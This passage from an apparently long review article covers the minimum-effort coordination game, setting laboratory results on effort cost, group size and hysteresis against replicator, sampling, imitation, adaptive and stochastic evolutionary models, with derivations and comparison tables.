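Myung and Romero point out that payoffs rise slightly between c = 0.95 and c = 0.99, although one would expect them to fall steadily as effort becomes more expensive. They attribute this to groups with very expensive effort giving up sooner and so wasting less. The payoffs fit this explanation. If everyone had chosen 1, each player would have earned 6,000 francs per round at c = 0.95 and 5,960 at c = 0.99. In the first five rounds, players earned 969 francs per round less than this at c = 0.95, but only 699 less at c = 0.99. They therefore wasted 270 francs less at the higher cost, which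 more than offset the 40-franc reduction in earnings at effort 1.

The saving appears in the data, but the evidence that it would happen again is weak. Over the first five rounds the gain is 230 francs, with a p-value of 0.11. Over all 15 rounds it shrinks to 90 francs, with a p-value of 0.21, and the payoff at a cost of 0.99 is the same as at 0.9. Among experienced students the gain in the first five rounds is larger, 416 francs, and statistically significant. However, these tests treat the 60 results for each cost as independent when they come from 15 groups, whose members share a minimum, so the p-values understate the uncertainty. At each of the three highest costs, players also did worse on average than if they had chosen 1 in every round, which any of them could have done alone.

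The claim that groups converge faster when effort costs more has better support, but it depends partly on how one measures convergence. One measure, the spread of efforts among everyone playing at a given cost, stayed wide at costs of 0.05 and 0.5. But by the end, 86 or 87 percent of those players were making a best reply, so most groups had evidently settled, and the spread was wide because some had settled high and others low. In *Designing Experiments with Computational Testbeds*, an earlier report on the same experiment, Myung and Romero (2009) used another measure and found no statistically significant differences in speed. The best replies in the first five rounds are more convincing evidence for the claim. Even so, a group can converge more easily on an effort of 1 than on 7, because one stubborn player is enough to bring the others down, so some of the extra speed at higher costs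 probably comes from groups converging on lower efforts.

Average effort was surprisingly low, at only 4.9, when effort was almost free. Nearly all the students in van Huyck and colleagues' much larger groups reached 7 when effort cost nothing. Rotating students between costs may have contributed, since a student playing at a cost of 0.05 could have come straight from a group where effort had collapsed at a cost of 0.99.

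### When the cost changes during play

Romero (2011), in *The Effect of Hysteresis on Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, tested directly whether past costs matter. Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its past as well as on present conditions. At Purdue University, 128 students played 60 rounds in fixed groups of four, choosing between efforts of 1.5 and 6. In half of the groups, the cost of effort, c, started slightly below zero, rose in steps to slightly above 1, and came back down. In the other half, it started high, fell, and rose again. Each group therefore played three rounds at c = 0.5 while the cost was rising and three while it was falling.

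| Direction of cost change | All four chose high effort, first time at c = 0.5 | All four chose high effort, second time at c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Low to high to low | 85% | 56% |
| High to low to high | 13% | 69% |

On the first pass, groups that had previously faced a low effort cost succeeded 85 percent of the time, while groups that had faced a high cost succeeded only 13 percent of the time, although both were now playing the same game. Groups that had almost always failed at c = 0.5 mostly succeeded at that cost after a period of lower effort costs.

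Among students who had started with a low cost of effort, 66 percent still chose high effort when the cost had risen to c = 0.99. They would earn 6 cents if everyone else did the same and lose $4.44 if anyone did not, while low effort would have earned them about 2 cents for certain. The experimenter paid out only 3 of the 60 rounds, chosen at random, which reduced the expected loss and the expected gain from each round by the same proportion.

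The costs below zero and above 1 mattered because they make one effort best whatever the others do, so each group went through a stretch in which everyone had good reason to make the same choice. Van Huyck and colleagues' costless rounds did something similar, but effort in most of their large groups still collapsed when the cost returned. Romero's groups were smaller and had only two choices, and their cost rose gradually instead of jumping back to 1/2. Any of these differences might explain why high effort survived, but the experiment doesn't show which.

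*Coordinating with Incomplete Information* (Li, 2023), an undergraduate thesis at the University of Virginia, studied pairs whose members could have different effort costs. In the experiment, 80 students chose among five efforts, with c at either 0.15 or 0.65. The main analysis covers the first ten rounds, when pairs stayed the same. Some students knew their partner's cost, and others knew only that it was equally likely to be high or low. Among those who didn't know, players with the same cost began with similar efforts. Their efforts later diverged according to their partner's actual cost, so they were reacting to the partner's behaviour. Li concludes that costs affected pairs' eventual efforts more than information did. The comparison between known and unknown costs is less reliable, because each combination of known costs appeared in just one session during these rounds.

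In Li's pilot, six students played in lasting pairs with two possible efforts. At a cost of c = 0.65, where low effort is risk-dominant, all six had reached the higher effort by the third round. The sample is too small to prove much, but the result fits earlier evidence that partners who stay together can coordinate on high effort even when it is quite risky. It also suggests that c = 1/2 does not separate success from failure in every setting.

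### What the results say about equilibrium

These results are consistent with people playing equilibria, because equilibrium theory predicts that players will match each other's effort but not which effort they will match on. In Myung and Romero's groups, between 86 and 98 percent of players were making a best reply by the end, whatever the cost of effort. Most were playing an equilibrium or something close to it, but it was much more often a low-effort one when effort was expensive.

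The results do contradict the further assumption that cost has no influence on which equilibrium people reach. The clearest case is the repeated game with changing partners. Its two treatments started from similar choices, so if every student had moved towards the last partner's effort, efforts should have followed similar paths at both costs. Instead, they moved in opposite directions. Copying whichever player in the pair earned more doesn't explain the results either. The player with the lower effort always earns more, because both receive the same minimum and the other has paid for more effort. That rule would pull efforts down at every cost, but at c = 1/4 they went up.

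The scatter of choices, unlike the response to cost, is some evidence against exact equilibrium play. In the last three rounds of the six two-player sessions, efforts within a session still had a standard deviation of 5 to 12 units, so many pairs were failing to match even after average efforts had stopped changing much. The players were all students at American universities, playing for small sums over an hour or two, and people with more at stake or more time might well match more closely.

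## What evolution predicts without errors

Evolutionary game theory models a large population in which each member uses some strategy, in this game an effort level, and strategies that earn more become more common. This happens among animals because the successful ones leave more offspring, and it might happen among people because they copy whoever seems to be doing well. The approach looks promising for this game because it doesn't assume that players work out what others will do, and the main difficulty in the game is guessing what everyone else expects.

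The best-known model of this kind is the replicator dynamics. If xₑ is the share of the population choosing effort e, that share changes at the rate

dxₑ/dt = xₑ × (payoff of effort e − average payoff in the population)

where the payoff of an effort is its average over all the partners or groups a player might meet. Efforts that earn more than the population average spread, and the others shrink. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) explains, Karl Schlag derived this equation from a simple rule of imitation. Each player picks someone at random from the whole population and compares their payoffs in the last round. If the other person earned more, the player switches to that person's strategy, with a probability proportional to the difference. Since players only copy, an effort that nobody uses never appears.

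A second idea is the evolutionarily stable strategy, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price made popular in 1973. Once everyone uses such a strategy, it earns more than any other strategy, called a mutant, that a few players take up. Testing for this only requires comparing payoffs after the mutants have arrived, without modeling how strategies spread.

### Why every common effort is stable in random pairs

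Suppose that players meet in random pairs and choose between a low effort and a high effort, which differ by d. Let x be the share of the population choosing high. A high-effort player always pays cd more than a low-effort player, and gets d more in return only when the partner also chooses high, which happens with probability x. So the lead of high effort over low is

d × (x − c)

If everyone chooses high, mutants who choose low earn less than the rest as long as they make up less than 1 − c of the population. If everyone chooses low, mutants who choose high earn less as long as they make up less than c. Both limits are above zero whenever c is between 0 and 1, so a small enough group of mutants always dies out. The argument works for any two efforts on the scale, so every common effort is evolutionarily stable. Each is also stable under the replicator dynamics.

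Some critics conclude from this that the theory fails. In *An Application of Evolutionary Game Theory to Social Dilemmas*, Iyer, Reyes and Killingback (2014) argue that the replicator dynamics do not favour any equilibrium over another, although people choose lower efforts when effort costs more. Li, Cong and Wang (2016) make the same objection in *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics of minimum-effort coordination games*, and both teams propose their own models.

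The cost of effort may affect how people play even though it doesn't change which states are stable. A stable state is one that a population returns to after a small disturbance, but the players in the experiments began far from a common effort. Where they end up depends on their starting efforts as well as on which states are stable.

The human results that Iyer and colleagues describe are also an odd test of the replicator dynamics. They match Goeree and Holt's one-shot game, in which students chose once at each cost. The dynamics describe how behaviour changes from round to round, so they cannot explain a difference already present in people's first choices. The repeated game with changing partners is a fairer test.

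### The same start at different costs

Take a population in which one third of the players choose effort 1, one third choose 2 and one third choose 3, and let them meet in random pairs. A player at effort 3 faces a minimum of 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, so the average minimum is 2. For a player at effort 2 it is 5/3, and for a player at effort 1 it is always 1. Subtracting the cost of effort gives these payoffs, which follow from the payoff formula alone and don't come from a published study:

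| | c = 1/4 | c = 1/2 | c = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Effort 2 | 1.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Effort 3 | 1.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Population average | 1.06 | 0.56 | 0.06 |

At c = 1/4, effort 3 earns the most and spreads fastest. Its payoff lead over effort 2 equals its own share of the population minus c, so the lead widens as it spreads, and eventually everyone chooses 3. At c = 3/4 the opposite happens and everyone ends up choosing 1, while at c = 1/2 everyone ends up choosing 2. All three outcomes are stable at each of these costs, but the cost determines which one the population reaches from the same starting point.

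Goeree and Holt's repeated game began much like this, with first choices spread about evenly at both costs. From that start, the replicator dynamics would move the two populations apart from the first round, in the same directions as the students moved, so the cost effect is not evidence against the replicator dynamics. The scatter that remained in the last rounds is better evidence against them, because under the replicator dynamics everyone should eventually settle on one effort.

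A stable state's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. With two efforts and random pairs, the basin of high effort is every starting share of high-effort players above c, so it covers three quarters of the possible shares when c = 1/4 and one quarter when c = 3/4. The risk-dominant effort has the larger basin. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* (2018) notes that this is true of two-choice coordination games in general.

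*Picking strategies in games of cooperation* lists this dependence on the start among the limits of deterministic models, since a theory that needs the first choices as an input can't predict an outcome without them. This matters less in an experiment, because the experimenters record the first choices, but those choices still need to be explained.

### Larger groups have smaller basins

The same calculation works when players meet in random groups of n instead of pairs. High effort now pays off only if all n − 1 others choose it too, so its lead over low effort becomes

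d × (xⁿ⁻¹ − c)

which is positive only if x is above c^(1/(n − 1)). This expression already appeared as the confidence that a player needs in each of the others. Here it is the share of the population that must choose high effort at the start if high effort is to spread.

Peña and Nöldeke (2023), in *Cooperative Dilemmas with Binary Actions and Multiple Players*, study a broad class of games with two choices. One case, a project that succeeds only if every group member contributes, is the two-effort game. They find that it has exactly two evolutionarily stable strategies, everybody contributing and nobody contributing, however large the group. So group size, like cost, moves the boundary between the two basins of attraction but doesn't change which states are stable.

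In groups of 15, that boundary is very high. At c = 1/2, about 95 percent of the population must start with high effort. Lowering the effort cost c to 1/10 reduces the required share only to 85 percent, and lowering it to 1/100 reduces the share to 72 percent.

With seven efforts, one can start the replicator dynamics from the choices that van Huyck and colleagues' students made in their first round. Suppose players with those first choices met in random groups of 15. Only 2 of the 107 students chose 1, so there would be about a 77 percent chance that none of the other 14 members of a group chose 1. Effort 2 would earn the most at first, with a payoff of 0.77 compared with 0.50 for effort 1 and −1.15 for effort 7. The highest efforts would then disappear so quickly that the share choosing 1 would grow as well. Once that share passed 4.8 percent, effort 1 would earn more than any other, and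 everyone would end up choosing it.

For the students who changed partners every round, the same calculation predicts that everyone ends up choosing 4. Their first choices averaged 4.4, so the predicted change in the average is small. The observed average showed no clear trend.

Goeree and Holt's sessions with re-matched groups of three also fit this prediction. If first choices are evenly spread, the best effort is 151 at an effort cost of c = 1/10 and 128 at c = 1/2. Actual efforts started between these two values, then moved up at the lower cost and down at the higher one.

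This is a good record for a theory said to be unable to account for cost or group size. However, the calculation assumes that players are always drawn afresh from a much larger population, whereas the large groups of van Huyck and colleagues stayed together for the whole treatment, and this difference matters.

### When players look at only a few rounds

The replicator dynamics use the true average payoff of each effort, which no player in an experiment could know. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2023) instead assumes that each player looks at a small random sample of past rounds, notes the minimum in each, and chooses the effort that would have earned the most in those rounds. Players always choose the effort they intend to, but their sample may be unrepresentative.

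Suppose a player has seen k rounds, and somebody chose low effort in one of them. For each unit of difference between the two efforts, high effort would have earned 1 − c more than low effort in each of the other k − 1 rounds and c less in that one. High effort is still better over all k rounds if k is greater than 1/(1 − c), which means more than 2 rounds when c = 1/2, more than 4 when c = 3/4, and more than 10 when c = 0.9.

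Suppose that nearly everyone chooses high effort and a tiny share ε chooses low. In groups of n, the minimum is low in a fraction of about nε of rounds, so a player who samples k rounds sees at least one such round with probability about knε. If a fraction q of players sample so few rounds that seeing one such round makes them choose low effort, the share newly choosing low effort is about qknε. Low effort spreads when this share exceeds ε, that is, when qkn is greater than 1.

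With 15 players and c = 1/2, high effort becomes unstable if about 7 percent of players judge by a single round. At c = 3/4, one bad round is also enough to put off players who look at three rounds. They are three times as likely to see a bad round, so high effort becomes unstable if only about 2 percent of players judge this way. Low effort doesn't have this weakness, because a player would switch to high effort only after seeing a round in which all n players chose it, and that almost never happens when high effort is rare.

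So some evolutionary models without errors don't make every common effort always stable. In this one, high effort is stable under fewer conditions when effort costs more or groups are larger, and Arigapudi and colleagues point out that the experiments show the same pattern. They also find that a mixture of players with small and large samples can keep both efforts in use indefinitely, which might help explain why choices stay scattered. But the result depends on how many rounds people take into account, and that number is an input to the model.

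### When the whole population is one group

Each group of 14 to 16 students in the original experiment is better described as a whole population playing a single game together. Crawford's 1991 evolutionary argument depends on this distinction.

Suppose everyone in a group chooses 7 in the dollar game, so each player earns $1.30. If one player drops to 6, the minimum falls to 6. That player then earns $1.20, while the others, who still pay for an effort of 7, earn $1.10. The player who cut effort loses 10 cents but ends up ahead of the others, who lose 20 cents each.

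In general, a player who cuts effort by d loses (1 − c)d, while each of the others loses d. A person who cared only about their own earnings would not do it. But evolution works on relative success, so a strategy that earns more than the others spreads even if it makes everyone poorer, including its own users. Crawford calls this beggar-thy-neighbour selection. A player who raises effort above everyone else's gains no such advantage, because the minimum doesn't change and only that player's earnings fall. The lowest effort is therefore the only evolutionarily stable strategy in whole-group play.

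This is consistent with the result for random pairs, where every strict equilibrium is evolutionarily stable, because payoffs jump only when everyone is in one group. In random pairs, a few low-effort players hardly affect anyone else because most people never meet them, and the average payoff of high effort falls smoothly as their number grows. When everyone is in one group, a single low-effort player is enough to reduce the payoff of high effort by the full amount.

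Crawford proves that selection between strict equilibria depends on this jump in payoffs. If payoffs vary continuously with the shares of the population playing each strategy around a strict, symmetric equilibrium, the equilibrium is evolutionarily stable. Rare mutants then have almost no effect on the others' payoffs, so they can succeed only by doing well for themselves, and anyone who leaves a strict equilibrium does worse. In the whole-group minimum game, payoffs are continuous in this way at effort 1, where nobody can lower the minimum further, but not at the other six effort levels. In the median game, they are continuous at all seven, since a few stray choices don't change the median. This matches the contrast between van Huyck and colleagues' minimum and median experiments.

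However, as Crawford himself says, a perfectly sharp jump in payoffs can't be essential to how people behave. If the rules let a small fraction of the group choose low effort without spoiling the result, high effort becomes evolutionarily stable, but he doubts that many experts would expect people to play much differently. The calculation for random groups of 15 supports his view. Payoffs there are continuous and high effort is stable, but only barely, because low effort by fewer than 5 percent of players is enough to start a decline.

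### What cost does in whole-group play

Since everyone in a single group shares the same minimum, payoffs differ only by what each player pays for effort. The minimum cancels out of the replicator equation, leaving

dxₑ/dt = xₑ × c × (average effort − e)

Effort levels below the average become more common and those above it become less common, whatever the cost of effort, c. Average effort therefore falls at a rate of c times the variance of efforts in the group. A group at c = 3/4 falls three times as fast as a group at c = 1/4, but both go through the same stages and reach the same end.

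This prediction fits the evidence on cost much worse than the random-pair model's did. In Myung and Romero's fixed groups, average effort ended far higher at c = 1/2 than at c = 0.9. Most of the groups at c = 1/2 had settled by the end, some on high efforts, so the difference doesn't seem to be just that they were slower to reach 1.

Pairs that stay together are an even clearer counterexample. Each pair is a population of two in which the player with the lower effort always earns more than the other, so the argument for the lowest effort should apply fully. Yet most of these pairs raised their effort to 7. Crawford treats them as a special case because the simple model leaves out strategies for influencing a partner's later choices.

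The replicator dynamics also don't fully explain the large groups, even though the prediction is correct there. Without mutants, the dynamics end at the lowest effort that someone in the group already uses, but most of van Huyck and colleagues' large groups fell below their first minimum. Mutation, or something like it, must account for part of the decline.

Mutations in animals happen by accident, but a student who cuts effort does so on purpose, so Crawford asks why an intelligent person would ever leave an efficient equilibrium when it means earning less. He answers that players choose their efforts but not their beliefs, and that differences in their beliefs about each other can take the place of mutations. This makes the explanation a theory of learning, in which evolutionary stability is only a guide to where the process leads.

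### How large a population must be

The usual laboratory session falls between a lasting pair and an unlimited population of strangers. Ten or twenty people meet in changing pairs, so one player's low effort affects a noticeable share of the others.

Suppose that all N members of a population choose the same effort and one of them cuts it by d. That player loses (1 − c)d. Each of the others meets the player with probability 1/(N − 1) and loses d when they meet, an average loss of d/(N − 1). The common effort is evolutionarily stable if the player who cuts effort loses more than the others do, that is, if 1 − c is greater than 1/(N − 1). Rearranged, this is Crawford's condition:

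N > (2 − c)/(1 − c)

The same reasoning applies to random groups of n. Each other player is in the low-effort player's group with probability (n − 1)/(N − 1), so N must be greater than 1 + (n − 1)/(1 − c). The second column of figures is calculated from this condition.

| Cost c | Pairs: N must be greater than | Groups of 15: N must be greater than |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2.3 | 19.7 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 29 |
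| 3/4 | 5 | 57 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 141 |

The sessions with changing pairs were easily large enough for every common effort to be evolutionarily stable. Van Huyck and colleagues used 14 to 16 students at c = 1/2, and Goeree and Holt used ten at c = 3/4. At c = 0.9, a session of ten would have been too small, and only the lowest effort would have been stable.

The experiments with groups of 15 do not meet the condition. Each group is the whole population, so N is 15 and the condition fails at any cost above zero. Drawing groups of 15 at random from 30 people would just satisfy it at c = 1/2, but this seems very unlikely to prevent a collapse, since high effort would still need about 95 percent support to spread. The condition determines whether a population can resist one deviant, and the first round of these experiments already contained dozens of deviants.

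### Copying the partner who earned more

Schlag's rule has players compare themselves with someone from anywhere in the population. In practice, people may see only the results of those they have just played with. In *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics*, Bilancini, Boncinelli and Campigotto (2021) study players who meet in pairs and sometimes copy their partner, but only if the partner earned more.

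In the minimum-effort game, the partner with the lower effort always earns more, by c times the difference between their efforts, so players only copy lower efforts. Bilancini and colleagues call a strategy supreme if it always earns more than an opponent who uses a different one, and they prove that a supreme strategy takes over whenever somebody uses it at the start. The lowest effort is supreme in this game at every cost above zero.

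Whether players raise or lower their effort can depend on whom they compare themselves with. If a population is split evenly between efforts 1 and 3 and c = 1/4, a player at 3 who meets a player at 1 earns 0.25, while the player at 1 earns 0.75. When two players at 3 meet, each earns 2.25. Averaged over all meetings, effort 3 earns 1.25 and effort 1 earns 0.75. A player who compared earnings across the whole population would tend to move up, while one who looked only at their partner would move down or stay put.

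If pairs form at random and the chance of copying is proportional to the difference in earnings, the share of players choosing each effort level changes according to the same equation as in whole-group play. In both cases players compare themselves with people who got the same minimum, so the benefit of a high minimum cancels out and only the cost of effort differs. Pairing high-effort players mostly with one another makes meetings between unequal efforts rarer, which slows the decline of high effort but doesn't reverse it.

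Bilancini and colleagues show that the lowest effort still takes over when players use some other rule in up to half of their revisions, provided they always copy a partner who earned more when they do follow the imitation rule. The guarantee is weaker if they are less likely to copy. With a 10 percent chance of copying, it holds only if they use other rules in up to about 9 percent of revisions. When the cost of effort is low, differences in earnings are small, and people who respond in proportion to them would rarely copy, so a modest amount of some other behaviour might be enough to push efforts up.

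It is hard to tell whether people compare payoffs in this way by looking at players who were above the minimum. They usually lower their effort in the next round, but they would do that whether they were copying a partner who earned more or making a best reply to what they had just seen. Players at the minimum are more informative. They earned at least as much as their partner, so an imitator would have no reason to change.

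Crawford reports that in van Huyck and colleagues' re-matched pairs, players at their pair's minimum did change, raising their effort by 1.1 on average in the next round, while those above it lowered theirs by 1.0. Some of this could be chance. If people's choices fluctuate, the lower member of a pair will tend to choose a higher number next time and the higher member a lower one. The rise in effort in Goeree and Holt's sessions at c = 1/4 is harder to dismiss, because students who copied better-earning partners could only have lowered their effort.

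## Errors and mutations in an evolving population

When players meet in random pairs and make no errors, the cost of effort can affect which common effort a population reaches, but it can't move the population away from that effort afterwards. The two teams that saw this as a failure of the standard theory each added a source of randomness. Iyer and colleagues assume small errors in every encounter, while Li and colleagues assume that players occasionally switch to a new effort at random. In both models, a population can leave a common effort, and the cost determines the direction it moves.

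### Smoothing the kink in the payoff

When a player with effort x meets a partner with effort y, the player's payoff rises by 1 − c for each unit of x up to y and falls by c for each unit above y, so the payoff has a kink at x = y.

Iyer and colleagues argue that such a sharp kink could exist only in a world free of error. People misjudge what a partner is doing, or put in slightly more or less effort than they meant to, so a player who intends to do a little more than the partner may end up doing less. Let h be the probability that the player counts as the one with the higher effort after these errors. It rises smoothly from near 0, when x is far below y, to near 1, when x is far above y, and it equals 1/2 when both intend the same effort. The smoothed payoff is

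(1 − h) × x + h × y − c × x

since the minimum is x when the player counts as lower and y when the player counts as higher.

The next step uses adaptive dynamics, a method from evolutionary biology for traits that vary continuously. Everyone in a large population chooses effort y, except a rare mutant who chooses a slightly different effort x. The selection gradient is the slope of the mutant's payoff with respect to x, evaluated at x = y. If it is positive, mutants with slightly higher effort earn more than the rest and replace them. The same comparison then applies at the new effort. If the gradient is negative, effort falls in the same way.

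The slope has three parts, with h′ standing for the slope of h:

- (1 − h)x contributes 1 − h − xh′.
- hy contributes yh′.
- −cx contributes −c.

Together they give 1 − h − (x − y)h′ − c. At x = y the term containing h′ vanishes, however steep h may be, and h is 1/2. This leaves

selection gradient = 1/2 − c

The result requires only that two players who intend the same effort are equally likely to end up making the lower effort, so the form of the smoothing does not matter.

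For example, suppose two players both intend an effort of 140, and one of them adds a unit. This player would have been the lower one half the time, so the extra unit raises the minimum by half a unit on average. The extra unit costs c, so the player gains a quarter of a unit on net when c = 1/4 and loses a quarter when c = 3/4. Effort therefore rises to the top of the range when c is below 1/2 and falls to the bottom when c is above it. Risk dominance gives the same threshold for two players.

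These errors have this effect because they are small but happen all the time. Trembling-hand perfection also assumes errors, but it rules out none of the equilibria because its errors are rare, even if they can be large. If a partner almost always chooses exactly 140, then 140 is the best reply. If the partner's effort is always slightly off, a player cannot match it exactly and has to decide on which side to err. When the cost of effort is low, it is better to choose slightly too much.

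### Why the steps have to be small

The selection gradient describes only very small changes. A mutant who intends d more than everyone else gains

d × (1 − c − h)

where h is now the probability of counting as higher with that lead. At c = 1/4 the mutant gains only if this probability is below 75 percent. Suppose that each player's error typically amounts to about 2 units (a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2). Moving from 140 to 141 then pays, but moving straight to 145 doesn't, because the mutant would almost always be the higher of the two and waste most of the extra effort.

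So large jumps still fail to dislodge the old equilibria, and a population has to climb in steps no larger than the errors. This is a strange picture of the seven-number games. At c = 1/4, moving from 4 to 5 is worthwhile only if a player who chooses 5 has more than a 25 percent chance of ending up, after errors, with a lower number than a partner who chooses 4. People don't mark the wrong number on a form that often. The errors would have to be in guessing what the partner will choose. Those can certainly be large, but they are much the same as strategic uncertainty.

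The model also predicts more movement than experimenters have seen. At c = 1/4, a population that had reached 150 should continue to 170, and at c = 3/4 it should end at 110. In Goeree and Holt's longer sessions, average efforts levelled off well short of these limits.

Iyer and colleagues checked their analysis with simulations lasting 20,000 generations. All players started with the same randomly chosen effort and tended to copy those who earned more, and a copied effort sometimes changed slightly. Average effort ended high when c was below 1/2 and low when it was above. This held for every amount of smoothing and both copying rules they tried, and changing the network of contacts made little difference.

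They also ran the game without smoothing. Effort still went from high to low as the cost increased, though usually less sharply, so the result does not depend on the errors that the model is built on. Mutation probably explains this, because it keeps the efforts in a population spread out. For a player in the middle of that spread, half of all possible partners choose higher effort and half choose lower, so one more unit of effort again changes the expected payoff by 1/2 − c. Iyer and colleagues found a different result in the traveler's dilemma, a game in which two people each name a sum, both receive the lower one, and whoever named the higher sum pays a penalty to the other. In that game the payoff jumps when one player's claim passes the other's, and without smoothing claims stayed low whatever the penalty.

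### The threshold in larger groups

Iyer and colleagues analyse only pairs. The following extension to groups of n is a new derivation, not taken from a published study.

Suppose that all n players intend the same effort, and that each one's actual effort differs from it by an independent error drawn from the same continuous distribution. Exact ties then have zero probability, so exactly one player is lowest, and by symmetry each player is lowest with probability 1/n. A player who intends a tiny amount d more raises the minimum by d in that case and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The expected benefit is d/n and the cost is cd, so

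selection gradient = 1/n − c

With two players this is 1/2 − c, as before. The threshold cost falls to 1/3 with three players and to about 0.07 with fifteen, because a player in a large group is rarely the one whose effort sets the minimum. Maximising the game's potential function gives the same threshold between high and low effort, c = 1/n.

In a finite population, a mutant's extra effort also helps the other members of the mutant's group. When players form random groups of n from a population of N, the comparison between the mutant and everyone else gives

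(N − n) / (n(N − 1)) − c

For pairs drawn from ten people, the threshold is 0.44 instead of 0.5. If the whole population plays as one group, N equals n and the first term is zero, so effort falls at every positive cost, as it does without errors. But people who adjust their effort by watching only their own earnings would follow 1/n − c even in a fixed group, so this formula is worth comparing with both kinds of experiment.

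| Experiment | Group size | Cost c | 1/n − c | What happened to effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, changing partners (Goeree and Holt) | 2 | 1/4 | 0.25 | Rose |
| Same | 2 | 3/4 | −0.25 | Fell |
| Pairs, changing partners (van Huyck and colleagues) | 2 | 1/2 | 0 | No clear trend |
| Lasting pairs (van Huyck and colleagues) | 2 | 1/2 | 0 | Rose to 7 in most pairs |
| Threes, changing partners (Goeree and Holt) | 3 | 1/10 | 0.23 | Rose to the upper limit |
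| Same | 3 | 1/2 | −0.17 | Fell |
| Lasting threes (Knez and Camerer) | 3 | 1/2 | −0.17 | Ended all over the scale |
| Lasting fours (Myung and Romero) | 4 | 0.05 | 0.20 | Ended at 4.9 out of 7 on average |
| Same | 4 | 1/2 | −0.25 | Ended at 4.5 out of 7 on average |
| Large lasting groups (van Huyck and colleagues) | 14–16 | 1/2 | about −0.43 | Fell to 1 in most cases |

The formula predicts the right direction in all five experiments with changing partners, including the one in which effort hardly moved. It also fits the large groups. It predicts poorly for small groups that stay together, where members can influence one another and early successes or failures can last. The clearest problem is Myung and Romero's groups of four. A cost of 1/2 is twice the threshold for these groups, yet average effort ended nearly as high as it did at a cost of 0.05.

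In Romero's experiment with rising and falling costs, groups of four behaved very differently at c = 1/2 depending on the costs they had faced before. This isn't another counterexample, because his players could choose only between efforts of 1.5 and 6. A population can't move gradually between two efforts so far apart, so the model would leave both equilibria in place in that game.

### A finite population with mutation

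When Iyer and colleagues published their model in 2014, they noted that nobody had yet applied stochastic evolutionary dynamics to the minimum-effort game. Under these dynamics, reproduction in a finite population depends partly on luck. Iyer and colleagues expected this approach to show the effect of cost too, but doubted the usual assumption that payoffs hardly affect who reproduces. Li and colleagues used the approach two years later and kept that assumption.

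Their population has N members, each with an effort between 0 and 1, and everyone plays the two-player game with everyone else. Evolution then proceeds one step at a time:

- A player's fitness is e^(δ × average payoff), where δ, the intensity of selection, measures how much payoffs matter. (Li and colleagues use the total payoff, which only changes the scale of δ.)
- At each step one player reproduces, with a probability proportional to fitness, and the offspring replaces a randomly chosen member.
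- The offspring usually inherits the parent's effort. With probability u it is a mutant, with an effort drawn at random from the whole range.

A generation consists of N such steps, so the expected number of mutants per generation is Nu. Selection is weak when δN is much smaller than 1, and reproduction is then almost random. New mutants keep arriving, so the population never settles permanently, but one can calculate the average frequency of each effort level over a very long time.

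*Mutation—selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies* (Antal, Traulsen and colleagues, 2008) had already given a simple rule for this in games with a finite number of strategies. Under weak selection in a large population, a strategy is more common than average if L + Nu × H is positive, where L measures how well the strategy does when mutations are rare and H how well it does when they are frequent. The strategy with the largest sum is the most common. Li and colleagues apply the version for continuous strategies.

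When mutations are rare, nearly everyone uses the same effort until a single mutant's descendants either die out or take over. Only two efforts, p and q, are involved in a takeover, and what matters is how much better p does than q when each has met both itself and the other. Effort p earns (1 − c)p against itself and min(p, q) − cp against q, while q earns (1 − c)q against itself and min(p, q) − cq against p. The minimum cancels, leaving a difference of (1 − 2c)(p − q). Averaged over every q from 0 to 1, this is

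L = (1 − 2c)(p − 1/2)

So when c is below 1/2 the highest effort has the advantage, and when c is above 1/2 the lowest does.

When mutations are frequent, all efforts are present in roughly equal numbers, and what matters is how p does against a random partner. The average minimum is then p − p²/2. Subtracting the cost, and the average payoff of the whole population, gives

H = (1 − c)p − p²/2 − (1/3 − c/2)

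The slope of L + Nu × H with respect to p is (1 − 2c) + Nu × (1 − c − p). Setting it to zero gives the most common effort:

p = 1 − c + (1 − 2c)/(Nu)

If this is more than 1 or less than 0, the most common effort is 1 or 0, respectively. For example, when Nu = 4, the most common effort is 0.75 + 0.5/4 = 0.875 at c = 1/4 and 0.25 − 0.5/4 = 0.125 at c = 3/4. The table shows the most common effort for different numbers of mutants, along with the equivalent on the laboratory scale from 110 to 170.

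| Mutants per generation (Nu) | Most common effort, c = 1/4 | Most common effort, c = 3/4 | On the 110–170 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | 1 | 0 | 170 and 110 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 162.5 and 117.5 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 158 and 122 |
| 50 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 155.6 and 124.4 |
| Very many | 0.75 | 0.25 | 155 and 125 |

With few mutants, the most common effort is at one end of the scale. As mutants become more frequent, it moves towards 1 − c, the best reply to a partner whose effort is completely random. At c = 1/2, the most common effort is undefined when mutations are very rare, because all efforts then do equally well. Otherwise it is exactly 1/2.

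### The most common effort and the average

Goeree and Holt's students ended with average efforts of 159 at c = 1/4 and 126 at c = 3/4, close to the 155 and 125 given by Li and colleagues' formula. But the formula gives the most common effort, not the average, and under weak selection the two are far apart.

The average effort follows from combining their expression with Antal and colleagues' formula for how common each strategy is. Neither paper gives the result, which is

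average effort = 1/2 + δN(1 − u)(1 − 2c) / (24(1 + Nu))

With δN = 0.1 and c = 1/4, the second term is only about 0.002 even when mutations are very rare, which puts the average effort at 140.1 on the laboratory scale. At Nu = 4 the average is 140.03. The distribution of efforts is almost flat, and the most common effort at Nu = 4 is only about 0.15 percent more common than a typical one, which is too small a difference for an experimenter to notice.

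In simulations with 100 players, Li and colleagues found that average effort was near the midpoint when selection was weak. As selection became stronger, the average moved further from the midpoint, up or down depending on the cost. When mutations were rare, stronger selection did not change which effort was most common, but it increased that effort's lead over the others. With the right selection intensity, the model could probably produce an average effort of 159 at c = 1/4.

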